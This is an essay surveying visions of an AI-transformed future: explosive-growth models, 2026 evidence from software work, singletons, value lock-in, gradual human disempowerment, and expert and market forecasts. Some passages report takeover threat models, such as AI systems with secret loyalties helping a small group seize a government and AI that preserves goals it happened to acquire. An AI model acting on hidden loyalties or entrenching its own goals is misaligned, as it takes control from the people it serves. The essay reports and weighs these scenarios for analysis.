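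In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) distinguish three ways AI could speed up growth. If AI labour can be scaled up like capital, the economy again has increasing returns to scale, so doubling every input more than doubles output. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly. Finally, rapid automation could raise output greatly in a short time, even if growth slowed again afterwards.

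That last possibility is compatible with the weak-link argument, which implies a limit on how high output can go but not on how quickly it gets there. Doubling output over forty years adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, which people might hardly notice, while doubling it over five years adds about 15 points.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and find none of them decisive. They conclude that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly raise growth about tenfold, though they think high confidence in this is unwarranted. This claim is much more modest than Hanson's monthly doubling, so Caplan's objections about permits and land are weaker against it.

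In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, spending on chips and software lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes some bottlenecks, since human and automated tasks complement each other and users can add inputs in fixed supply, such as land. But as its designers acknowledge, it uses a single constant for how well AI can substitute for people, and it leaves out laws that might reserve some jobs, such as judging, for humans. Users can see the effects of a given value of that constant, but they can't use the model to find the right value.

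Both camps accept that AI could become very capable, and both include bottlenecks in their models. They disagree about whether, and how soon, AI can also take over the remaining tasks. With fixed proportions, output rises by 30 per cent when h falls by a factor of 1.3. To keep growth at 30 per cent through automation alone, each year AI would have to take over about 23 per cent of the work people still do. After five years people would be doing 27 per cent of the original work, and after ten years 7 per cent. If σ is 0.5, AI would need to take over only about 12 per cent of the remaining work each year.

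Slower automation produces slower growth, and if automation stops at 90 per cent of the work, the growth it causes stops too. If it reaches 100 per cent, the weak links disappear, and the economy can grow as fast as it can build machines, as in Hanson's em economy. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts with Jones's models, growth can similarly explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

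Some work might stay human whatever AI can do, because parents may want human teachers and voters may insist on human judges. Once everything else was nearly free, people might spend most of their income on such services, and measured growth would be low. But material goods would be abundant and machines would do almost all the work, so low growth would be poor evidence that AI had turned out to be an ordinary technology.

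People still do other tasks themselves because nobody trusts AI with them yet. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor describe software work as a sandwich in which people decide what to build, people or AI write the code, and people check the result and answer for it. AI has transformed the middle layer, but they argue that better models alone won't automate the outer two, which require accountability and a deep understanding of the business.

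This explains well why AI has not yet replaced programmers, but it doesn't show that AI won't. Understanding a business is partly an ability, which AI may acquire. Accountability is different, because customers want someone they can sue. But a company can accept legal responsibility for work that no employee has checked, if mistakes are rare enough for it to buy insurance. How long the outer layers last therefore depends partly on the reliability of AI, which developers are trying to improve.

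### What firms and economies show in 2026

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects because adoption has been unusually fast and legal barriers are few. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on software engineers cites studies in which developers spent between 9 and 61 per cent of their time coding. By the formula above, making all coding instant would multiply output by 1.1 at the low end and 2.6 at the high end.

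Gains in coding speed can therefore overstate gains in software output. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time needed for a release. If AI makes coding three times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, the team releases only 36 per cent more software. Narayanan and Kapoor point to many blog posts from late 2025 in which developers reported that agents wrote most of their code but had little effect on overall productivity. These are anecdotes from people who chose to write about their experience, but they are consistent with the calculation.

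AI's effect on programmers' jobs is visible but small. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This figure deserves little weight because companies report it themselves and it leaves out jobs they never advertise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI affects employment mostly through slower hiring.

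Companies across the economy have acted more on what they expect from AI than on what it has done for them. The essay on software engineers cites a *Harvard Business Review* survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, in which 21 per cent reported large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent reported large cuts because of AI they were already using. Even the 2 per cent may be too high. In another survey, 59 per cent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when they explain layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble.

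AI has had little visible effect on national statistics so far. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss an essay by the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in 2026 that American economic growth had been average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that looked easy to automate. Thompson thought this was what one would expect from a normal general-purpose technology.

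It is also roughly what someone who expects explosive growth should predict at this stage. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, according to figures Narayanan and Kapoor used in their original essay. If AI made those hours a quarter more productive, output per worker would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, which is hard to detect in national statistics. Even if AI reduced the time needed for that work to zero, output would rise by less than 4 per cent if different tasks still had to be done in the same proportions. In the earlier example of a take-off in which AI output triples every year, total growth in the first year is only 5 per cent.

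The small overall effect therefore doesn't favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect what the developers report, but a fast-growth model with complementary tasks predicts the same thing, as long as people still decide what to build and check the result. The two sides differ in what they predict next. If better AI takes over deciding and checking, the output of finished software should begin to catch up with the speed of coding, and people's share of the work should shrink by roughly 12 to 23 per cent a year. If people still do most of the deciding and checking after several more generations of models, it will be much harder to argue that AI only needs to improve to take over that work.

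## Who or what would control the far future

If machines come to do most of the work, whether in five years or fifty, somebody or something will still decide what the work is for. The visions differ most on who or what that will be. Most of the futures their defenders hope for or fear involve at least one of three end states.

In *continued competition*, the world has many independent powers, such as states, companies, AI systems or clans of ems, and none can stop the rest from growing.

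Bostrom introduced the term *singleton* for a world with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This authority can prevent any internal or external threat to its rule and controls major matters such as taxes and territory.

*Lock-in* means fixing values or institutions so firmly that they persist for a very long time. It can happen with or without a singleton. A world government that holds elections and revises its values and institutions is a singleton without lock-in. If two empires each build machines to preserve their founding ideology forever, and neither can conquer the other, both ideologies are locked in even though no singleton exists.

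### The dream time

*This is the Dream Time* takes its title from the Aboriginal Australian name for the age that established their society's values and laws. Hanson thinks later generations will see our era similarly. He expects today's wealth to be temporary, because growth will hit physical limits while groups that have many children keep multiplying, until most people live near subsistence again. He still thinks they will be "basically happy".

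Wealth also protects people from their mistakes. A poor farmer who is wrong about seed may lose the farm, while a rich voter can be wrong about economics for a lifetime and suffer little. Hanson concludes that beliefs and values that do nothing to help people survive influence history more now than they ever did before or will again.

Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had noticed the loss of cultural variety and selection pressure but had missed how much faster culture was changing. He also said he had thought too little about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), an interview with him, presents today's single world culture as a historical anomaly. When there were many separate cultures, one with ruinous customs could fail and others would replace it.

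The growth of the Amish shows that selection can start from a very small group. Selection could work much faster on ems or AI systems, which can copy themselves in minutes.

### Racing for the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applies this reasoning to space. He imagines colonists who settle a star, build up an economy and launch ships to other stars. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first gets it. If each colony launches N ships, and A ships must set out for one to survive the journey, then

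new colonies per colony = N / A

If each colony at the frontier founds more than one new colony, some colonists could launch earlier, with fewer ships, and still have enough descendants to continue. They would pull ahead and take the next stars. This goes on until each frontier colony founds only one new colony, even though it might launch a trillion ships. The original colonists' values make no difference to this result, because any colonists who stop to enjoy a star fall behind.

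If the danger is the same for every light year travelled, the number of ships needed grows exponentially with distance, and halving each ship's vulnerability reduces that number to its square root. In Hanson's example, a million ships that are twice as tough do as well as a trillion plain ones, and so do a thousand that are four times as tough. Frontier colonies would therefore put enormous resources into tougher ships.

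The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed applies only at the borders and might leave the interior of each region almost untouched. In a mailing-list reply of March 1998, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long, but said that someone would need to model it. In his paper, he predicts that very few colonists remain far behind the frontier and that large quiet regions still contain vast unused resources. The paper's title is therefore too gloomy, because anyone who preferred living well to racing could settle in those regions.

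Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with a model in which colonists make much longer hops and use limited resources. Crossing 100,000 light years takes 10,000 generations in hops of 10 light years, but only ten in hops of 10,000. A society that valued happiness could also join the race and postpone its pleasures until it was over, but it would need to pass on that intention unchanged, which is much easier over ten generations than over ten thousand.

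### What selection might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks what competition would do to minds. In one of his scenarios, ems learn to split themselves into modules. An em replaces its own arithmetic module with a better one that it rents, and later rents modules for language and for decisions about its life. Competitors gradually displace ems that insist on doing everything themselves. Eventually the economy might contain intelligent structures of every size but nobody who is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers are conscious but do only dull, repetitive work, because humour, friendship and art no longer help anyone compete.

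Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He claims only that past progress doesn't guarantee that evolution will continue to favour what we value. He allows that modules might work well together only in groups about as complex as a human mind. Play and art might also survive because they are hard-to-fake signals of ability, though he expects direct inspection by auditors to take fewer resources.

The argument needs three conditions, and it isn't equally strong on each.

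Selection would work much better on ems than on people, because copies of software share the original's values exactly, while children share their parents' values only roughly. Exact copying also prevents new variants, but Bostrom points out that learning, upgrades and new combinations of modules would still produce them. The original population would also include some people willing to give up all leisure and copy themselves without limit. Selection among today's AI systems is closer to dog breeding, because companies keep the models that customers want, and it favours human purposes only while those customers are human.

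A reader of Hanson's essay objected that whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction where it causes problems. A single country that did this would fall behind others in population, but it wouldn't necessarily lose its land. A small state with nuclear weapons can keep out much larger neighbours. If defence remains easier than conquest, restrictions could survive in many places.

*Limited resources.* Growth must eventually reach some physical limit, so this condition holds over a long enough period. But Bostrom notes that a losing group can either lose its resources and die out, or keep them while its share of the total shrinks towards nothing. He calls both outcomes disasters, because the faster group uses up resources that others could have put to better use. The people in the slower group, though, would die in the first case and live comfortably in the second.

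Selection also removes only what is a competitive disadvantage. If friendship makes workers more productive, as Hanson argues, competition will preserve it. The danger is real, but the argument doesn't show that we would lose what we value by default.

Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that still enjoy life. He doubts that a free market would protect them, partly because everyone might want such minds to exist in the far future while leaving others to pay. No single state could keep up the subsidy either, since rivals that spent everything on growth would overtake it. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. Hanson (2003) reached a similar conclusion in a message to a mailing list, writing that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants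 coordinate during a crucial era.

### The case for a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for much more than a world government. A dictatorship or a very powerful AI could be a singleton. So could a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another, if it has so many followers that everyone else would gain by joining. A singleton need not interfere much in daily life, and it could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy.

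All singletons can solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. A singleton could prevent arms races, divide up space before anyone used up its resources in a race to claim it, and change the rules of competition so that valuable ways of life survived.

A bad singleton could ruin everything at once. When a single state adopts a disastrous economic system today, its people can leave, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. A world with one authority has none of these remedies unless the authority deliberately maintains different societies within it.

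Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. His main evidence is that human groups have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. This trend holds over ten thousand years, but recent history is mixed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. International organisations have also multiplied, but none can overrule a major power.

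A singleton could also form quickly, if one AI project gained a decisive lead or if states united in response to a terrible war. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to lock-in, describes how a small group might use AI to seize a government. The AI systems could have secret loyalties, meaning hidden goals that favour one person or group, or they could be openly loyal to a bad ruler. A country taken over this way would become a singleton only if it went on to dominate the others.

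### How long values could last

Past rulers could never fix their values for good. They died, their heirs changed their minds, and their soldiers sometimes refused orders. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. They write that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an AI-run institution, that institution could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

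The easiest part is keeping the record intact. Suppose an archive holds 21 copies of a file, and every bit in every copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a given year. Once a year, a computer compares the copies and restores the value that most of them have. The archive gets a bit wrong only if at least 11 copies fail together:

chance per bit per year ≈ 352,716 × (1/1,000)¹¹ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸

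Here 352,716 is the number of ways to choose 11 copies out of 21. For a quadrillion-bit file kept for a million years, the chance of any error is about 1 in 3 million. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so the archive would have to keep them far apart and avoid running the same faulty software on all of them.

A perfect record can still be misread, as old constitutions often are. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could address this problem by preserving minds as well as texts. It could store an em of its founder, or an AI that understood the founder's wishes, and start a fresh copy whenever a dispute arose. It could also check its working AI systems against the original and reset any that had changed.

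Drift is the most serious objection to this plan. A mind from 2100 might not understand a dispute in the year 1,000,000, and if it learned enough to do so, it might no longer agree with its earlier self. Bostrom warned in 2004 that preventing all unwanted variants might require a static society, without experiments or self-improvement. Most people would consider that a serious loss, but a ruler who mainly wants to keep things as they are might not. Lock-in therefore looks easier for simple, rigid values than for values that depend on continued learning.

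If AI systems did the policing and fighting, rebellion would be less of a threat than it was to past regimes, since the AI systems would have no families or grievances of their own. But this assumes that engineers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend. If they can't, the institution might preserve whatever goals the AI happened to acquire.

A message takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so a central authority couldn't command its colonies and would have to send trusted copies of itself. If there were a billion colonies and each had a one in a billion chance of breaking away in any year, one would break away every year on average. Loyal neighbours could contain a rebel in the interior, but a rebel at the frontier might outrun them. Lock-in is therefore more believable for one solar system than for a galaxy. The expansion of the universe will also carry some regions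 permanently out of contact with each other, and by Bostrom's definition each could then be a singleton.

### Losing control gradually

Humans could also lose their influence without a coup, a war or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. A café makes coffee for customers who have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American output has gone to pay for labour. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their need for living followers to spread them.

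If AI replaces people in these roles, they may still vote and choose what to buy, but those choices will have much less influence. Firms that keep humans in charge lose customers to faster rivals. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI still more necessary. Companies then use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so the state is less able to correct the economy. Kulveit and colleagues say making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to stop this, because every owner would face the same pressure.

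Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. As an invented example, suppose people direct 95 per cent of spending at first and AI directs the rest. If spending directed by people grows by 3 per cent a year and spending directed by AI grows by 30 per cent, AI directs more than half within 13 years. After 30 years, people spend 2.4 times as much as at the start, but only 1.7 per cent of the total. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford to live.

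A small, largely harmless case from 2023 shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Early that year, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text became available as training data. Models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

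Countries with oil are a better test of the claim about states, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing people much. Saudi Arabia gives its citizens generous benefits and little political power, as the argument predicts. Norway remained a democracy, but it had been one for decades before it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, at least while it still needs them as workers and soldiers.

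Ownership is another possible safeguard. If people own the AI companies, AI that directs spending still does so on their behalf, just as a fund manager invests other people's savings. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. This reply is partly convincing, but owners don't need to follow every decision if the law lets them dismiss the manager. A bigger weakness of this safeguard is that most people own very little, so it might protect shareholders while everyone else lost influence.

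*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models the scenario as a chain in which capable AI spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer pay for basic needs. Most of the remedies it considers act late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and providing for those who lose out. These remedies suit absolute disempowerment well, since a basic income would let people without jobs pay for basic needs. A basic income would do less about relative disempowerment, because recipients would still depend on a state that had little need of them.

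*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This assumption matters more when the process is slow, because people have more time to interrupt it. A government could tax AI, reserve some decisions for people or spread ownership while voters still had power. But disempowerment can happen without anyone intending it, and climate change shows how slowly states act when each gains by waiting for the others. Relative disempowerment therefore seems a likely result of widespread AI if governments do little. Absolute disempowerment would require people to lose their property or their public support as well as their jobs.

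### Deciding what to aim for

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, hope that humanity will work out its values before it commits to anything permanent. Humanity would first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level. It would then spend as long as necessary, perhaps many centuries, debating what a good future would be before settling the stars or redesigning itself. They call this period of debate the *long reflection*.

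Somebody would have to stop impatient groups from going ahead before the reflection ended. An authority able to do this everywhere would be close to a singleton, and it might refuse to end the reflection or might decide its outcome in advance. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since people may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open. A limited treaty, such as a ban on claiming other star systems, would need less power than a world government and would leave people free to disagree about nearly everything else.

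In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom assumes that humanity has solved these political problems and asks what people would then do all day. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes two of the book's cases. In a "post-scarcity" utopia, AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In a more radical one, AI is also better at tasks such as raising children, so parents who raise their own may be giving them worse care. Bostrom thinks life could still be good, because people could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for their own sake, and set themselves goals that count only if they reach them without help, as climbers already do. He persuasively answers the worry that leisure would be empty, but he doesn't explain how to reach such a world from one in which those who choose leisure lose out to competitors.

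Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (2025), mostly by MacAskill, argue that avoiding disaster is only part of the task. They treat the expected value of the future as

chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

where a value of 1 means the best future we could realistically reach. Suppose the chance of surviving is 80 per cent and the value is 0.1. The possibility of not surviving costs 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while the shortfall if we do survive costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much. On these numbers, improving the futures in which we survive matters far more than making survival more likely.

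The conclusion depends on the 0.1, which many people would find strangely low for a peaceful and prosperous world. Forethought's reason is that a civilization could get most things right and still lose most of the possible value through a few moral mistakes, such as mistreating digital minds. If value is the product of ten factors, each at 80 per cent of its best, the result is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of the maximum, whereas if value is the sum of those factors, the result is 80 per cent. Someone who thinks that a good life for everyone is nearly as good as a future can get should reject the 0.1.

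Another hope in the essays is that groups with different values could trade. For example, a group that cares about wilderness and one that cares about distant galaxies could each get almost everything they want. Such trade needs several groups with secure property and no power to extort, so it fits a world of regulated competition better than rule by one group. The table shows how the main visions relate to the three end states.

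| Vision | Continued competition | Singleton | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Long Now | Compatible, if slow-changing laws and cultures can absorb the pressure | Not needed, and one bad authority could end the stewardship the project hopes for | Some continuity is the aim, but fixed values would close off the open future Hillis wants |
| The Age of Em | Assumed throughout, with many ems earning close to subsistence | Possible if one city or alliance outgrows the rest, but not assumed | Possible, since founders could store exact copies of themselves |
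| Concentrated AI take-off | Ends if the leader uses its advantage to stop its rivals | The most natural result | Easiest here, with values chosen by the leader or acquired by its AI |
| Widespread AI take-off | The most natural result, with gradual disempowerment as the main danger | Possible by treaty or after a catastrophe | Possible if several powers each fix their own values, or agree to fix some together |

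## How probable each future is judged to be

A forecast has a probability. Advice doesn't, but the belief behind it does. The Long Now's advice to plan for ten thousand years assumes that there will be somebody to plan for. Gott's rule gives that a chance of 2 per cent if the survivors must have an industrial economy and 95 per cent if they only have to be human. For a conditional scenario, the calculation has two parts:

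probability of scenario = probability of its condition × probability of its conclusions if the condition holds

The probabilities of the different visions need not add up to 100 per cent, because the visions cover different periods. One history could include ordinary growth until 2060, then an intelligence explosion, then a plateau.

### Multiplying out the Age of Em

Hanson's scenario depends on several claims all being true. The percentages in this table are invented, and each is the probability of a claim if all the claims above it are true.

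| Claim | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can emulate a human brain cheaply | 80% | 80% |
| They manage it while ems can still earn wages | 10% | 8% |
| Ems compete openly, with few limits on copying | 50% | 4% |
| Wages fall close to the cost of hardware | 80% | 3.2% |
| The economy doubles every month | 10% | 0.3% |
| Copies of about 1,000 people do most of the work | 50% | 0.2% |

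The first three rows make up the condition, and the rest are conclusions. Every added detail lowers the total, although a detailed story is usually easier to believe than a vague one. The second row matters most because it depends on Hanson's claim that ems will arrive before other AI gets very far. Somebody who expected AI to stall for decades might put that row at 50 per cent, which would make every later total five times higher.

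This method can also mislead. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each have a combined chance of about 35 per cent, so a critic can make almost any future look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Some steps may also be unnecessary. For example, wages could fall without the economy doubling every month.

Hanson replies that a scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely. In *The Age of Em*, he put the chance that his analysis would be useful at 5 per cent or more, though he later raised this to 80 per cent. Even the lower figure justifies the book, since a 5 per cent chance that nearly everyone will lose their wages is worth preparing for. Much of the analysis would also apply to other kinds of AI worker.

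### What researchers and forecasters expect

Most published probabilities about the long-term future concern AI. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

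The survey asks respondents when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. In 2007, Bostrom said that the expected date was receding by about a year every year. Since 2016 it has moved earlier, from 45 years away to 18.

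The survey asks people to assume that science continues without disruption, so its dates leave out wars, bans and collapses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The year 2042 may also not be anyone's answer. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each person gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

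The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with very good forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The panel's demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human.

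The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of this happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The 2050 date, which press reports may quote as the expected one, therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches one half around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047 if it happens.

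The same panel compared AI's likely effect by 2040 with earlier changes. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that it will be comparable to electricity, 24 per cent that it will be comparable to agriculture, and 11 per cent that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. So they see roughly a one in three chance of a change at least as important as the start of farming, the kind of break that Hanson's growth modes describe.

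The AI Futures Project expects faster change. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, it says that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). Kokotajlo has since said that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

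In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that misaligned AI literally kills everyone at 10 to 30 per cent. The second question is narrower, so the two groups differ by more than the gap between these figures.

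### How much depends on the definition

Forecasts for "human-level AI" differ by decades partly because they are about different things.

| Who answered | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI as defined above | about 2057 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
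| Scott Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | AI passes a long Turing test with informed, adversarial judges | 2029 |

The two AI Impacts rows are the best evidence that wording matters, because they come from the same survey. An occupation is a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later. Yet it is 56 years later, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Changing the question moved the date about three times as far as eight years of AI progress did.

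A loose definition can even put the date in the past. In October 2026, 22 per cent of 103 researchers surveyed by the publication Cybernews said AI already matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few people, sampling error alone could move that figure by about 8 points either way. About 2,700 forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a combined 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about a 20 per cent chance of their version of AGI by 2039.

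It also matters whether a forecast is about what AI can do or what people use it for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it gains that ability. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, a date that someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology might accept.

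Better definitions wouldn't remove all the disagreement. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, so it is fairly clear whether AI has solved one. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated how likely AI was to do so by 2040. A quarter of the experts said about 81 per cent or more and another quarter said about 30 per cent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

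### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Surveys also use very different definitions of an explosion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study about whether AI could soon progress at three times its earlier pace, making as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) concerns the argument that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

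Opinions also vary with where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers have seen more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe their work is important.

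Some of that evidence became public on 5 November 2026. METR reported that AI development at Anthropic, measured by test scores, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't check the result.

Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, since feedback too weak to sustain itself can still eventually double the pace of progress. But if the pace is still rising, the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

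Economists expect much smaller effects on growth. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4 per cent a year, even under rapid progress. Four per cent is far below the 30 per cent that Davidson calls explosive. Economists may be right that bottlenecks will limit growth, but all their experience comes from economies that needed human workers.

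### What interest rates suggest

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023) proposed a test based on interest rates instead of people's stated opinions. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they argue that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should rise if investors expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. People have little reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

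A standard approximation is

real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. With θ at 1, impatience at 1 per cent, growth at 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. If growth rises to 30 per cent, the rate rises to 31 per cent. If growth stays at 2 per cent but the yearly risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the rate is 13 per cent.

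*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that such beliefs should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Bonds are therefore a better guide to those beliefs than shares in AI companies, whose prices also depend on which companies succeed.

When Chow and colleagues first presented the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen, but in 2025 the American government could still borrow for 30 years at roughly 2.5 per cent above inflation, which is about what the formula gives for ordinary growth.

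However, investors who are merely unsure would move rates much less than these examples suggest. Let P be the chance that, by the time a 30-year loan is due, AI has made the repayment almost worthless to the lender, who is either extremely rich or dead. The lender then wants the repayment to be 1 / (1 − P) times as large. Spread over thirty years, this adds

−ln(1 − P) / 30

to the yearly rate. If P is 20 per cent, the rate rises by only 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for the effect of government debt or central bank policy. If P is 50 per cent, it rises by 2.3 points, and at 80 per cent by 5.4. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think a transformation within thirty years is nearly certain, but they can't rule out a chance of one in five.

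Another objection, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If AI only made existing goods cheaper, extra money would soon matter less. But if it also created something new and valuable, such as treatments that add fifty healthy years, people might save more to afford it, and rates could fall.

It is also doubtful that people who fear extinction borrow and spend as the theory says, since most would probably go on saving in case they survived. Investors who think the market is wrong can't easily correct it. They could bet against long-term bonds, but they might wait years for other investors to agree, and they couldn't collect their winnings if humanity went extinct.

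### A bet that ends in 2029

Kurzweil has made one of the few long-range forecasts with a date, a test and money at stake. In 2002 he bet Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake was $20,000, and the winner chooses which charity receives the proceeds. It was the first wager on Long Bets, a project of the Long Now Foundation, which otherwise avoids predictions.

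Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each spend two hours in written conversation with the computer and two hours with each of three people. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

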